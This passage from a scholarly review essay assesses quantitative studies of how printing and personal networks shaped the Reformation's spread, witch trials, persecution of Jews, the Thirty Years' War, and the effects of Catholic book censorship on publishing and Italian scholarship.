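Towns and families chose which students to send to Wittenberg. Becker and colleagues found no link between a town's adoption of the Reformation and its students who had enrolled there between 1512 and 1516, before Luther was famous. This makes it less likely that long-standing ties to Wittenberg explain the result. But after 1517, a family may have sent a son to Wittenberg because it already favoured Luther. Enrolment would then partly reflect local support rather than cause it, which would also explain why earlier enrolment had no link to adoption.

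Becker and colleagues acknowledge that Luther's network was not random and that their regressions probably omit something. They turn to simulations for further support.

### Simulating the spread

The simulations use 328 cities and a map of trade routes from historical atlases. The network is sparse, with an average of about three direct links per city and about seven steps between any two cities. Each simulation begins with Wittenberg and six nearby cities as Protestant and runs until no more cities convert. Becker and colleagues then compare the result with the 68 cities in the network that were actually Protestant by 1530.

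In simulations where the Reformation can move only along trade routes, and a city converts once two of its trading neighbours have, it never spreads beyond the original seven cities. Giving cities with just one Protestant neighbour a 10 percent chance of converting raises the average only to 13 cities. The other simulations give every city linked to Luther a fixed chance of converting, with or without further spread along trade routes. The table shows the average number of Protestant cities at the end.

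| Chance that a link to Luther converts a city | Luther's links only | Luther's links and trade routes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 | 26 |
| 20% | 29 | 47 |
| 32% | 42 | 69 |
| 40% | 51 | 81 |
| 50% | 62 | 94 |

Luther's links alone would produce 68 Protestant cities only if each link had a 56 percent chance of converting a city. That is implausible, because only 36 percent of the linked cities were Protestant by 1530. When trade routes are included, a 32 percent chance is enough. Becker and colleagues conclude that Luther's contacts started the Reformation in scattered places and that it then spread to their neighbours through trade. Oldenburg, for example, had no link to Luther. In 1528 a theologian trained at Wittenberg arrived from Bremen, Oldenburg's main trading partner, and the council soon abolished the Catholic mass.

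Luther's contacts were widely scattered, which may in itself have helped the Reformation spread. Hsiao and Christakis (2026) found that attempts to spread a practice through well-connected people can fail when those people are clustered.

The match with the real total of 68 Protestant cities provides limited support for the model, because Becker and colleagues could vary the conversion chance until the model produced that number. Their regressions suggest a much lower figure, with any link to Luther raising the chance of conversion by 12 to 14 percentage points. At 14 percent, the combined model would produce about 34 Protestant cities, half the real number. Something the simulations leave out would have to account for the other half. The simulations don't include a city's own politics or what its people have read as causes of conversion, so they cannot rule out either explanation.

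The simulations also cannot resolve the objection about Luther's choice of contacts, because they start from the assumption that his links converted cities and calculate what would follow.

With trade routes alone, the spread stops at seven cities because no other city has a direct route to two of them. That result could change if the map is missing a few roads. *Non-robustness of diffusion estimates on networks with measurement error* (2024) shows that forecasts can be far too low even when the share of missing links is close to zero. A slight error about where the spread began can also greatly change where it is predicted to go.

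The actual pattern is consistent with some influence between neighbours. Of cities with no Protestant trading neighbour, 6 percent converted, compared with 33 percent of those with one and 64 percent of those with two or more. But trading neighbours often had the same prince, dialect and grievances, so these similarities could also explain the figures, as with the weaving towns.

### Students and the Hanseatic League

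An earlier study, Kim and Pfaff's *Structure and Dynamics of Religious Insurgency* (2012), examined how university students linked reformers to distant towns. Students heard radical ideas at university and brought them home, where they could connect local protests to a wider movement. For each city in the Empire with at least 2,000 people, Kim and Pfaff used enrolments to measure exposure to students from reforming universities and from loyally Catholic ones. Between 1523 and 1545, cities with greater exposure to reforming universities had higher odds of adopting the Reformation.

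Counting students at Catholic universities as well as Luther's students is better than counting Luther's alone. If enrolments only reflected how many educated people a town had, students at Catholic universities should have predicted reform too. But this comparison doesn't show whether students changed their towns or towns chose universities that suited their views.

Wurpts and colleagues studied northern Europe, where merchants in the Hanseatic League had traded together for centuries. Delegates from member towns met at assemblies, and many were relatives, friends or business partners. The researchers linked two towns if their delegates attended the same assembly between 1492 and 1516, and treated the link as stronger if those delegates met often or in small groups. The data cover 34 towns and 29 assemblies.

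Towns at the centre of this network were more likely to be Protestant by 1530. Hamburg, an early centre of the Reformation, was linked to 33 other towns, while Cologne, which stayed Catholic, was linked to 22 and had attended far fewer assemblies with them. Membership of the League no longer predicted reform once the regression included how closely a town was connected to the others. Earlier studies had used membership as a proxy for the general wealth of trading cities, so this result suggests that connections between towns mattered more than that wealth.

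The League's leaders did not intend this result. In 1525 their assembly condemned Luther's followers and resolved to ban the printing and sale of his works. If the network helped the Reformation, it did so by connecting people and making it harder for close partners to differ in religion.

But the evidence for complex contagion is indirect, because the study measures how well connected a town was before 1517, not how many of its partners had converted before it did. The most central towns, including Hamburg, Lübeck, Rostock and Wismar, were also close together and shared a language and a way of life. Wurpts and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the influence of contact from that of similar circumstances. They also chose the weighting between the number and strength of links that gave the most significant results, which overstates the significance, although other weightings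 gave significant results too.

### Erasmus and the opposition

Antwerp, Amsterdam and Utrecht all had links to Luther but did not adopt the early Reformation. They also had close ties to the Catholic universities of Louvain and Cologne, and their Habsburg rulers had Protestant preachers arrested and sometimes executed. A model that includes only Luther's supporters cannot explain such cases.

*Competing social influence in contested diffusion* (Becker, Pfaff and colleagues, 2023) therefore added the network of Desiderius Erasmus, the most famous scholar of the time. Erasmus opposed Luther's break with Rome and stressed the unity of the Church. The study combines data on both men's letters, travels and followers with data on trade routes. Luther's network was strongly associated with the spread of the Reformation, and Erasmus's with its suppression.

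The researchers compare Erasmus's influence to fire-fighting. His contacts did not prevent the Reformation from starting, but they held it back once it had begun to spread. In the earliest years, a city with links to Erasmus might therefore look no different from any other, and anyone who studied only those years would wrongly conclude that opposition had no effect.

The comparison also helps answer the objection about Luther's choice of contacts. Both men wrote mainly to educated and influential people. If a letter only showed that a town had such people, links to either man should have been associated with the same outcome, but they were associated with opposite outcomes. The comparison does not rule out that reform-minded people wrote to Luther and cautious people to Erasmus, and that neither man changed many minds.

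Network data also cannot show what a relationship meant to the people in it. A count of letters does not distinguish friends from enemies, so researchers have to read the letters to tell them apart. Schmidt (2026), in *Mapping Luther's Opponents*, argues for combining quantitative and qualitative methods to understand what individuals did.

### Do personal ties replace the printing explanation?

Becker and colleagues argue that printing cannot explain much of the variation in where the Reformation was adopted early, but their regressions do not test this directly. The regressions use a city's having a press by 1500 and its having printed Luther's works only as control variables, and the article reports no estimates for either. Wurpts and colleagues report that having a press had no significant link with adoption by 1530. But Rubin also found no effect for that year when he used no instrument.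 His large estimate appears only with the Mainz instrument, which neither network study uses.

Adjusting for the printing of Luther's works can also remove part of the effect of personal ties. If a student came home from Wittenberg and persuaded a local printer to publish Luther, the adjustment would exclude those pamphlets from the student's influence. Personal ties and print were hard to separate in practice, because recipients copied Luther's letters and sometimes had them printed, and merchants carried his pamphlets to towns without a press.

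The findings fit together best if print spread Luther's ideas and personal contact helped persuade towns to adopt them. Pamphlets spread so quickly that differences in access to those ideas cannot explain why one town converted and its neighbour did not. Personal ties could explain more of that difference, because someone had to persuade the council to take a serious risk. Printing could still have been necessary for the Reformation in every town. The followers of Jan Hus in Bohemia and John Wyclif in England had made similar complaints about the Church before the press existed, and their movements were crushed or survived only as isolated sects. But these are only two cases, and much besides printing had changed by 1517.

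The timing is less clear. In the study of northern Europe, a town's position in the Hanseatic network predicts adoption of the Reformation by 1530 but not by 1560, while Rubin's non-instrumental estimate for presses grows over the same period. Together these results suggest that personal ties mattered first and printing later. Rubin's instrumental estimates conflict with this order, because they show the largest effect of a press in 1530.

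Researchers could test the two explanations together by adding Luther's contacts to Rubin's regressions, both with and without the Mainz instrument. The network studies already use Rubin's data on cities, so most of the record matching is done. If the estimated effect of a press fell sharply, part of the original estimate probably reflected personal ties. An unchanged estimate would strengthen the case that local printing had a separate effect.

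## Printing, witch trials, the persecution of Jews and war

People who warn about new media often cite the violence of the two centuries after Gutenberg, including witch trials, attacks on Jews and wars of religion. The evidence linking printing to this violence is weaker than the evidence linking it to city growth or the Reformation. One study treats printing as a possible cause of witch trials, but two large studies, of anti-Jewish violence and of the Thirty Years' War, treat printed works as a result of religious change or war.

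### A handbook for witch-hunters

Europeans had believed in witches for centuries, but courts had seldom prosecuted them. Between 1450 and 1750, they tried about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about 45,000. *Ideational Diffusion and the Great Witch Hunt in Central Europe*, by Doten-Snitker, Pfaff and Hsiao, traces this change partly to a new theory of witchcraft. In the fifteenth century, some theologians began to argue that witches were conspirators in league with the devil rather than isolated village sorcerers, and that rulers had a duty to destroy them.

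Heinrich Kramer, a Dominican friar and inquisitor, set out this theory in the *Malleus maleficarum* ("The Hammer of Evil-Doers"), first published in Speyer in 1487. He also explained to secular judges how to investigate and convict witches, and defended the use of torture, hearsay and indefinite detention, which courts ordinarily did not allow. Printers in nine cities produced 28 editions in two waves, one up to 1520 and the other between 1574 and 1620. More than 800 copies survive, three times as many as survive of the next most popular manual.

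Nuremberg's council consulted the book in 1489 while considering charges against residents, and authorities in Trier relied on it to justify and conduct trials in the early 1580s. We can't tell from these cases how many trials would have taken place without it. Kramer's methods could also spread in person. In 1484, before Kramer published the book, a chaplain in Ravensburg asked him to help investigate women suspected of causing bad weather and plague. Two of the women died as a result. The chaplain then got a better post in nearby Isny and promoted a hunt that killed dozens of people.

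### The estimates for print and for neighbours' trials

Pfaff and Hsiao, who had also worked on the study of Luther's contacts, again combine data on cities with a map of trade routes in their research on witch trials. The data cover 553 cities with at least 2,000 inhabitants in and around the Holy Roman Empire. For each year from 1400 to 1650, the model estimates the odds that a city would hold its first recorded witch trial. A city leaves the data after that trial. About a quarter of the cities ever held one, so in an average year about one city in a thousand held its first.

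The model includes two measures of printing. One is the number of editions of the *Malleus* that appeared anywhere in the previous ten years. The other gives more weight to editions from nearby cities:

nearby editions = sum of (editions in each printing city ÷ √distance to that city)

An edition from 25 kilometres away therefore counts twice as much as one from 100 kilometres away. The model measures earlier witch trials and battles between Catholics and Protestants in the same two ways.

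The table gives the main estimates as odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means no association, and a ratio of 2 means the odds of a first trial double. For the counts and the weather, the ratio is for an increase of one standard deviation. For types of city, it compares cities of that type with other cities. The last column gives the range that has an 89 percent chance of containing the true value, according to the model.

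| Factor | Odds ratio | 89% interval |
|---|---|---|
| *Malleus* editions, all cities | 1.30 | 1.03 to 1.73 |
| *Malleus* editions, weighted by nearness | 0.88 | 0.63 to 1.07 |
| People tried for witchcraft, all cities | 0.35 | 0.23 to 0.52 |
| People tried for witchcraft, weighted by nearness | 3.4 | 2.5 to 4.7 |
| Religious battles, all locations | 3.6 | 2.1 to 6.3 |
| Religious battles, weighted by nearness | 0.20 | 0.08 to 0.45 |
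| Growing-season temperature | 0.91 | 0.79 to 1.05 |
| Growing-season rainfall | 0.98 | 0.84 to 1.14 |
| Free or imperial city | 4.8 | 1.8 to 12.8 |
| Member of the Hanseatic League | 0.12 | 0.04 to 0.32 |
| Seat of a bishop | 2.0 | 0.96 to 4.1 |

An increase of one standard deviation in editions, or 1.7 more in ten years, is associated with 30 percent higher odds of a first trial. For an average city, that corresponds to a rise in the chance of a first trial within a decade from about 1 percent to 1.3 percent. Doten-Snitker and colleagues call the association modest. Their interval comes close to including no effect, and the more usual 95% interval would be wider and probably include it.

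Trials in nearby cities have a much stronger association with a city's first trial. When the total number of earlier trials and the same total weighted by nearness both rise by one standard deviation, the odds of a first trial increase by about 20 percent. When only the unweighted total rises, the odds fall by 65 percent. New trials thus tended to start near recent ones, as they would if councils copied their neighbours.

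As with the Reformation, neighbouring cities may instead have acted alike because they shared a prince, a court system or a local panic. The surviving records are also uneven and probably overrepresent the Rhineland, and a cluster of well-documented trials can look like contagion. The model adjusts for this only by separating areas with good coverage from the rest. The negative estimate for the total may partly reflect which cities remained in the data, because by the time trials were common, many of the cities most inclined to hold them had already done so and left the sample.

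Well-connected cities were also more likely to start holding trials. The paper reports that the odds were nearly twelve times as high in a city one standard deviation above average on an index of links to other well-connected cities. This figure is hard to believe. The index runs from 0 to 1 with a standard deviation of 0.10, so the odds in the best-connected city would have been billions of times those in an average city. If the odds instead rise nearly twelvefold from the bottom of the index to the top, one standard deviation raises them by about 28 percent, which is much more plausible.

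### One edition count for the whole Empire

The total number of editions is the same for every city in a given year. In 1590, a city next to a press that had just issued the *Malleus* has the same value as a city hundreds of kilometres away. The data contain 125,163 combinations of city and year, but only 251 yearly values of this measure. Each value covers ten years, so the values overlap heavily. The estimate therefore effectively depends on two waves of printing and the gap between them.

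Anything else that changed across the Empire at the same times could therefore produce the association. Suppose that princes built up their criminal courts between 1570 and 1620, and that this alone led to more witch trials. Printers issued the second wave of the *Malleus* in the same years, so the book's estimated effect would include some of those trials. The totals for earlier trials and battles absorb part of such trends, but the reported model does not adjust separately for the period. If researchers adjusted fully for each year, they could not estimate the effect of the *Malleus* total, because it is the same for every city in a given year.

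Only the nearness-weighted measure would remain, and it provides no evidence that nearby editions led to trials. The estimate is slightly in the opposite direction. Doten-Snitker and colleagues respond that books can travel far without losing any content, so distance from the press should matter less than distance from a trial. This is reasonable for a long scholarly work. But if the *Malleus* reached the whole Empire at about the same time, there were no unexposed cities for comparison.

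Printers may also have reissued the book because persecution had created a market for it. The researchers test this by examining the nine cities that printed it. Only five had recorded trials, and three of those had none after 1489, so local demand does not seem to explain where printers produced the book. However, the test cannot detect demand from the rest of the Empire, which printers who sold there would have responded to. The argument that books travelled far, which explains why distance shows no effect, therefore also weakens this test.

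The result also depends on the ten-year window. With a five-year window, the association between editions and trials disappears, which the researchers interpret as a sign that people needed time to read and discuss the book. But copies could last much longer than ten years. The measure stood at zero during a large hunt in Wiesensteig in 1562–63, about four decades after the first wave of editions ended, yet magistrates could still have used copies from before 1520. The measure therefore captures the supply of new copies, not how many people had access to the book.

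Adding nine other witch-hunting manuals more than triples the average number of editions, but does not change the results or make them more precise. The paper concludes that the *Malleus* alone captures the influence of printed manuals. However, the number of editions may mostly reflect the period. Researchers could check this by testing whether editions of an unrelated book reissued in the same decades, such as a medical textbook, predict witch trials equally well. If they do, the association has little to do with demonology.

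### Church rivalry and the long delay

The economists Peter Leeson and Jacob Russ, who compiled the trial records used in this research, explain the trials differently. They argue that Catholics and Protestants competed for followers by prosecuting witches, so trials were most common where the conflict between the churches was most intense. On this account, the split in western Christianity caused the trials, and the content of printed manuals was secondary.

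The timing fits this explanation better than it fits a direct effect of the book. Trier's great hunt lasted from 1581 to 1593, Würzburg's from 1625 to 1631 and Bamberg's from 1627 to 1632, roughly 95 to 145 years after the *Malleus* was published. Courts in the sample had tried 63 people over the previous ten years in the median observation and 2,029 at the peak. Doten-Snitker and colleagues explain the delay as a gradual process in which officials learned the theory, then watched other cities apply it, and finally hired specialists in witch-hunting. This could be right, but an account that allows a delay of any length is hard to test against the dates. The church rivalry explanation also has a delay to account for, since the Reformation began more than forty years before Wiesensteig's hunt.

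The evidence from battles for the rivalry theory is mixed. First trials were more common in decades with many battles between Catholics and Protestants, but less common in cities close to the fighting. Battles are an imperfect sign of competition for worshippers, and an army nearby could also have kept courts from sitting. The theory also concerns how many people courts prosecuted, but the model covers only when a city held its first trial, so a city with one suspect counts the same as a city that went on to kill hundreds.

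Both explanations can be partly true. Rulers could have hunted witches because of church rivalry and used the procedure in Kramer's book to do it. The researchers do not claim to have refuted the other explanations.

The results on government are also mixed. Some scholars argue that weak rulers could not restrain popular demands for persecution. Consistent with this, free and imperial cities had nearly five times the odds of a first trial. But members of the Hanseatic League, which were often equally independent in practice, had about one-eighth the odds of other cities. Location may explain the difference, because the League's towns were mostly in the north and east, far from the presses that issued the *Malleus* and from the main religious frontier.

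The study finds no link between witch trials and the weather, contrary to the theory that people blamed witches for failed harvests. This is weak evidence against the theory. The weather figures come from a climate model, which reproduces long-term conditions better than the weather of a particular summer. The data also leave out villages and small towns, where people would have felt a bad harvest most directly.

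### Attacks on Jews and expulsions

Mass violence against Jews in Germany long predated printing. Between 1348 and 1350, people in many towns blamed Jews for the Black Death and killed them. Research on earlier and later persecutions has emphasised political and economic causes. Doten-Snitker (2020), in *Contexts of State Violence*, studied expulsions of Jews from cities in the western Holy Roman Empire between 1000 and 1520, a period that overlaps with printing only in its last seventy years. Most cities never expelled their Jewish residents, despite a growing emphasis on Christian purity. Rulers who expelled Jews were trying to strengthen their authority in contests with other Christian rulers.

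Other economists have linked persecution to bad weather. Warren Anderson, Noel Johnson and Mark Koyama studied the period from 1100 to 1800, which begins more than three centuries before the press. A study of the Russian Empire between 1800 and 1939 found that bad weather led to more pogroms where Jews made up a larger share of lenders.

If printing affected anti-Jewish violence, it most likely did so through the Reformation. Becker and Pascali (2016), in *Religion, Division of Labor and Conflict*, examined 1,274 German cities where Jews lived at some point between 1300 and 1900. For each century from 1300 to 1700, they recorded whether people in the city killed Jews or the authorities expelled them. They used difference-in-differences to compare cities that had a Protestant ruler in 1546 with cities that remained under Catholic rule.

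Before the Reformation, the two groups followed almost the same trend. Afterwards, killings or expulsions of Jews became 7 percentage points more common in Protestant cities relative to Catholic ones, a large difference given the average frequency of 15.5 percent per century. Violence against Jews was falling over the long run, but in Protestant cities it rose during the sixteenth century.

Becker and Pascali attribute this shift to competition in moneylending. The Catholic Church forbade Christians to lend at interest but tolerated Jewish lenders, so Jews provided a service that Catholics needed. Protestants were more accepting of interest, so Christians could enter the trade and compete with Jewish lenders. Consistent with this account, the shift was about three times as large in cities where Jews had lent money before 1500 as in other cities.

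Luther's writings are another possible explanation. He urged his readers to burn synagogues, destroy Jewish homes and drive Jews out of the country. If his tracts caused some of the violence, printing may have contributed to it. The difference between lending cities and others is evidence against this explanation, because Luther's message was the same everywhere. But lending cities were larger and did more trade, so readers there may have had easier access to his works. The regressions adjust for how violence changed over time in lending cities generally, but not for the possibility that Protestant lending cities had more of Luther's tracts than other Protestant cities.

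Becker and Pascali measured attitudes through printed books, using 88,517 German and Latin titles from the Universal Short Title Catalogue. Like Dittmar and Seabold, they classified books by the wording of their titles, using 201 known anti-Jewish works as examples, and they counted the 0.2 percent most likely to be anti-Jewish. Their main comparison covers 74 cities with at least 20 editions and the same religion as the surrounding countryside. After they adjusted for the total number of books, anti-Jewish publishing rose by about 7 percent in Protestant cities relative to Catholic ones. When they added cities whose religion differed from that of their surroundings, the estimate fell by about a third and was no longer statistically significant.

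Some of the books in this count were not mainly about Jews. One defends Christianity against pagans, Jews, Muslims and wayward Christians, and another discusses whether Christians may associate with Jews, Turks, heathens or convicted heretics. Part of the increase may therefore reflect the general rise in religious polemic that the Reformation produced. More importantly, the analysis estimates only how the Reformation changed what printers published, not whether those books led anyone to attack or expel Jews.

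Neither Becker and Pascali nor Doten-Snitker isolates the effect of printing on violence. The data could support a first attempt, because 149 German cities produced at least one book by 1600. Researchers could test whether violence increased more in Protestant cities with a press than in those without one. They would need dates more precise than a century, because data by century would group a pogrom in 1510, before Luther's tracts, with one in 1590. They would also need to account for cities that had expelled their Jews before 1450, where later violence was less likely with or without a press.

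### Did printing cause the wars of religion?

Printing helped spread the religious quarrel that divided the Empire. But to show that it caused the later wars between Catholics and Protestants, we would need evidence that without the press the wars would not have happened, or would have been smaller.

Dittmar comes close to the stronger claim when discussing why press cities in Germany and the Netherlands grew slowly. The press may have benefited these cities economically while also promoting a religious conflict that destroyed them. Spanish forces besieged Leiden, later the home of the Elsevier publishing house, and the city lost a third of its people. The output of German presses fell by about 80 percent during the Thirty Years' War (1618–48). Dittmar adds that presses in Protestant cities concentrated on religious propaganda, which had little immediate economic use. Dittmar therefore argues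 that researchers should not treat the wars as unrelated to printing.

This is an interpretation of the growth figures, not a separate estimate. It depends on a chain of causes, and the evidence gets weaker at each step. Pamphlets clearly spread Luther's arguments, and Rubin's uncertain estimates suggest that a local press helped turn cities Protestant. Dittmar does not measure how far the religious division led to war, or how much worse the war was for cities with presses.

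Comparing cities with and without presses would not show whether printing caused wars. The comparison measures only relative effects, so if printing had caused a war that reduced the population of every town by a fifth, it would miss the whole loss. And if armies did more damage in large, rich cities, where presses were more common, press cities would have suffered more even in a war unrelated to printing.

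Two wars offer a rough check on whether printing caused religious conflict. Bohemia went through a long religious war in the 1420s and early 1430s, decades before Gutenberg's press, so print was not necessary for such a conflict. The Thirty Years' War began with a local revolt in 1618, a century after Luther's theses. All the major continental powers then intervened, and their struggle for dominance made religion increasingly secondary. Print may have sustained religious hostility over that century, but churches, schools and princes did too.

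### The Thirty Years' War and rulers' propaganda

The best quantitative evidence on this war concerns its consequences. In *Crisis, State Capacity, and the Rise of Autocracy*, Bosshart and Weigand (2025) followed 2,230 towns in 478 states of the Empire each year from 1500 to 1789. Before the war, many rulers shared power with regional parliaments, in which nobles, towns and sometimes peasants negotiated over taxes. Bosshart and Weigand tested whether these parliaments were more likely to disappear where armies had been present, and identified 863 towns with a recorded troop presence.

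After the war began, the chance that a town's parliament had been eliminated rose by 11 percentage points more in towns exposed to troops than in other towns, compared with an average chance of 16 percent over the whole period. Direct taxation by the ruler without parliament's consent increased by 6 points from an average of 7 percent. The two groups of towns had followed similar trends before 1618.

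Armies did not choose their routes at random, so Bosshart and Weigand also constructed an instrument. They calculated the fastest routes between the fortified towns that each campaign targeted, then measured each town's distance from the nearest route. A central town would lie near a route in almost any war, and its position could also have affected its politics. They therefore used military letters and plans to identify routes that commanders had considered but not taken. They combined real and alternative routes into 1,000 possible versions of the war and subtracted each town's average distance across these versions from its actual distance.

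Frankfurt an der Oder lies on the army's route in every version, so its exposure can't be attributed to chance. Schweinfurt lies on the route in only some versions, so its exposure was partly luck. This method handles the problem of location more carefully than the studies based on distance from Mainz, because it compares each town's actual exposure with its exposure under realistic alternative routes.

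The resulting estimate for parliaments is 64 percentage points, with a standard error of 24. This supports the direction of the effect but is six times the simple estimate. Bosshart and Weigand suggest the estimate is larger because the method picks out remote towns that would otherwise have had little contact with a central government, where an army's arrival changed the most. The wide margin of error makes the exact size unreliable.

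They attribute the loss of parliaments mainly to how armies were supplied. Armies lived off the towns they passed through, and organised taxation did less damage than plunder. Rulers who arranged the taxes gained officials and revenue that they kept after the troops left. The effect on parliaments was about 13 points where the army and the local ruler were on the same side, which made such arrangements easier, and 8 points where they were not. Courts could limit the effect, which was only about 3 points in towns that had sued their ruler in the Empire's high court shortly before the war, compared with 12.5 elsewhere.

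The study treats print as one of the ways rulers consolidated their power. In towns exposed to troops, the numbers of ruler prints with military titles and of ruler portraits both increased after the war began. Both increases were at least as large as the average level across all towns and years, and neither had begun before the war. Rulers also interfered more with town institutions, and a larger share of local nobles entered military service.

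War strengthened rulers, who then used print to justify their authority. This is almost the reverse of the usual warning that print leads to war. The study does not rule out that pamphlets helped cause the conflict, because it measures official images and not the religious literature of the preceding century. It also does not show that the propaganda worked. Bosshart and Weigand found few surviving accounts of what ordinary subjects thought, so the prints and portraits may have persuaded people or merely accompanied the new taxes and troops.

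## Rulers' responses to printing and the Reformation

Early printers worked with little interference, but the Reformation gave rulers strong reasons to control them. Catholic authorities listed forbidden books, many princes took over Church property, and Ottoman sultans did not authorise a Turkish press until the eighteenth century. These responses changed printing's effects in each place, so they also affect estimates of those effects.

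### Lists of forbidden books

In 1521 the emperor Charles V banned the reading or possession of Luther's works. From 1544 Catholic authorities, beginning with the University of Paris, issued systematic lists of banned works, known as indexes. Pope Paul IV's first Roman index of 1559 condemned about 1,000 writings. More than half contained nothing against religion, but their authors had left the Catholic faith. Printers and booksellers protested, and a revised list followed in 1564. France and most of Germany never accepted it, so enforcement depended on local rulers.

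Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert (2021), in *Freedom of the Press?*, tested whether the lists worked. They took 2,953 author entries from a modern edition of the indexes, merged pseudonyms and variant spellings to identify 2,118 people, and looked them up in the Universal Short Title Catalogue. Software proposed matches between similar names, and the researchers checked the uncertain ones by hand. They attributed 95,939 editions, or 13.5 percent of those printed up to 1650, to authors on the lists.

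They matched by author rather than title because titles vary too much between editions. An author therefore counts as forbidden even if an index named only one work, although for about 65 percent of these authors the indexes banned everything they wrote.

The researchers used a difference-in-differences design. For each author, city and decade, they recorded whether the city's printers published anything by that author. They then compared the change after an index appeared for authors it named with the change for other authors. Each comparison covers cities within 500 kilometres of where the index appeared and the three decades on either side of its publication. A slump in a city's whole book trade should affect both groups of authors, so it is less likely to distort this comparison than one between cities.

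The table uses figures from a later draft, *Freedom of the Press?* (2023). The second column gives the chance that printers in a given city published a forbidden author in a given decade before the index. The other columns give the estimated change in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

| Index | Chance before (%) | Change, all cities | Change inside the issuing state | Change outside it |
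|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, 1544 | 6.6 | −1.5 (0.6) | −2.1 (0.7) | −1.3 (0.6) |
| Louvain, 1546 | 6.3 | −1.3 (0.5) | −2.5 (0.7) | −1.0 (0.5) |
| Venice, 1549 | 5.7 | −1.4 (0.5) | −3.0 (1.2) | −1.2 (0.5) |
| Rome, 1559 | 1.5 | −0.5 (0.3) | −0.4 (0.2) | −0.5 (0.3) |
| Antwerp, 1569 | 4.1 | −0.4 (0.3) | −0.5 (0.5) | −0.3 (0.2) |
| Parma, 1580 | 2.6 | −0.6 (0.2) | −0.7 (0.2) | −0.5 (0.2) |
| Munich, 1582 | 3.8 | −0.3 (0.2) | −1.2 (0.3) | −0.2 (0.2) |

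The Paris index reduced a forbidden author's chance of publication by 1.5 percentage points, or 23 percent of the level before the index. The 2021 version of the paper gives the same estimate but puts the earlier level at only 2.3 percent, so it reports a fall of about two-thirds. The later draft corrects the calculation in its results but still mentions two-thirds in its introduction. When the comparison covers only one decade on either side of the index, the fall is smaller, at 1.2 points from a level of 9.4 percent, or 13 percent.

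Most of the estimated falls were larger inside the state that issued the index, as expected if enforcement mattered. But there were also falls for forbidden authors outside that state after the Paris, Louvain, Venice and Parma indexes. Printers abroad may have complied voluntarily or lost customers in the places with a ban. Alternatively, interest in these authors may have been fading everywhere, in which case the ban explains only the difference between the two columns. For Paris, that difference is 0.8 points, about half the overall estimate.

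Becker and colleagues tried to rule out fading interest as an explanation by checking earlier trends and adjusting for when each author first appeared in print. The estimates hardly changed. However, they calculated their standard errors as if observations of the same author in two cities were independent. A single ban covered both cities, so the true margins of error are probably wider.

The results for Spain show how this method can miss effective censorship. The Spanish index of 1551 appears to have lowered the chance of publication by only 0.2 percentage points, but the chance was already below 1 percent. The Spanish Inquisition, founded in 1478, had been pursuing authors and printers for decades, so there was little left for the index to suppress.

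For five of the seven indexes examined, printers who had published authors before the index banned them were also 30 to 50 percent less likely to print anything afterward. This estimate is less convincing because the affected group includes only firms that were already printing before the index, while the comparison group seems to include firms that opened later. Ordinary retirements could therefore look like closures caused by censorship.

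### Notable people and city growth

Cities that kept printing forbidden authors attracted more notable people. The 2023 draft uses a Wikipedia-based database of 32,156 people who were born or died in European towns between 1450 and 1650. It assumes that people who died away from their birthplace had moved to the place where they died for work. When a city doubled its output of forbidden books, about 3 percent more notable newcomers died there in the following decade, after adjustment for the city's total output. The link was strongest for academics and for forbidden books in vernacular languages.

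In the 2021 version, which covers German-speaking lands, the link appears in Catholic cities but not in Protestant ones. This fits the idea that thinkers valued places that resisted censorship, since printing these books in a Protestant city required no defiance of the Church. But a tolerant council could have attracted both thinkers and bold printers. Some of the newcomers may have written the forbidden books themselves. A reformer who moved to a city, published there for ten years and then died would produce the same pattern.

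The evidence on city growth is weaker. Becker and colleagues measured how the forbidden share of each city's books changed between 1520–1550 and 1551–1580. They report that a rise of one standard deviation was associated with a population 7.5 percent larger in 1600. After adjustment for city characteristics, the estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level. The published formula also subtracts the later share from the earlier one, so taken literally, the result means that cities grew faster where the forbidden share fell. This is probably an error in the formula. The 2023 draft also drops the growth analysis but repeats its result in the conclusion. The claim that censorship slowed city growth therefore has little support for now.

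### Italian scholars under censorship

Italy lost its lead in scholarship while the indexes were in force. Blasutto and de la Croix (2023), in *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, counted the editions that modern library catalogues list for members of Italian universities and academies. The median fell from 93 editions for published scholars of 1470–1539 to 27 for those of 1680–1749. Across Europe the median barely changed, from 53 to 51, while in Britain and Ireland it rose from 77 to 137.

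The Church banned work by 11 percent of the Italian scholars of 1470–1539 but by 4.6 percent of those of 1680–1749, according to the working paper by Blasutto and de la Croix (2022). The banned scholars were at first far more productive than the rest, but the gap later narrowed. Talented people may have moved to safer subjects, or the Church may have become more lenient. Italy was also growing poorer, which could have reduced scholarship even without censorship.

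To separate these causes, the researchers built a model with two kinds of books, compliant and nonconformist. Each generation reads books of both kinds, keeps the best idea of each kind and tries to improve on it. Printers then choose the more valuable of an author's two projects. If R is the ratio of nonconformist to compliant authors, the model implies that

R in the next generation = (1 − β) × R²

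where β is the share of nonconformist books that the Church removes. R is squared because a higher ratio gives the next generation both better nonconformist ideas and more books in which to find them.

The researchers estimate β at 18 percent, largely from the share of scholars whose work the Church banned. They estimate that 52 percent of authors were nonconformist in 1470–1539, and that this share fell to 29 percent by 1680–1749 under censorship but would have risen to 62 percent without it.

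The model treats economic decline separately from censorship. The number of books people can afford follows Italian income per head, which fell by about 20 percent after 1470. Lower income slows the growth of both kinds of knowledge equally and leaves R unchanged. The researchers can therefore rerun the model with one cause removed at a time. Without censorship, the average logarithm of publications per scholar would have been 43 percent higher in the last period. If income had not fallen, it would have been 12 percent higher. About half of the effect of censorship comes from talent moving into compliant work.

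The 43 percent refers to a logarithm, so the implied loss of publications is much larger. The gap of 1.82 log units means a typical scholar would have published about six times as much without censorship. Such a large effect from removing fewer than one in five nonconformist books depends heavily on the squared term. Without censorship, the nonconformist share grows if it starts above 50 percent and shrinks if it starts below. The estimated starting share of 52 percent is barely above that threshold, and the same formula would have reduced a starting share of 49 percent to about 42 percent by the last period even without an index.

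The model also includes only two causes of decline. If war, plague or guild rules harmed scholarship in ways that income figures do not capture, the estimated effect of censorship could include their effects too. As a check, Blasutto and de la Croix applied the model to Britain, assuming no censorship and less initial knowledge, and using British incomes. The model matched the rise in British publications fairly well. That makes the explanation more credible, but Britain differed from Italy in many other ways.

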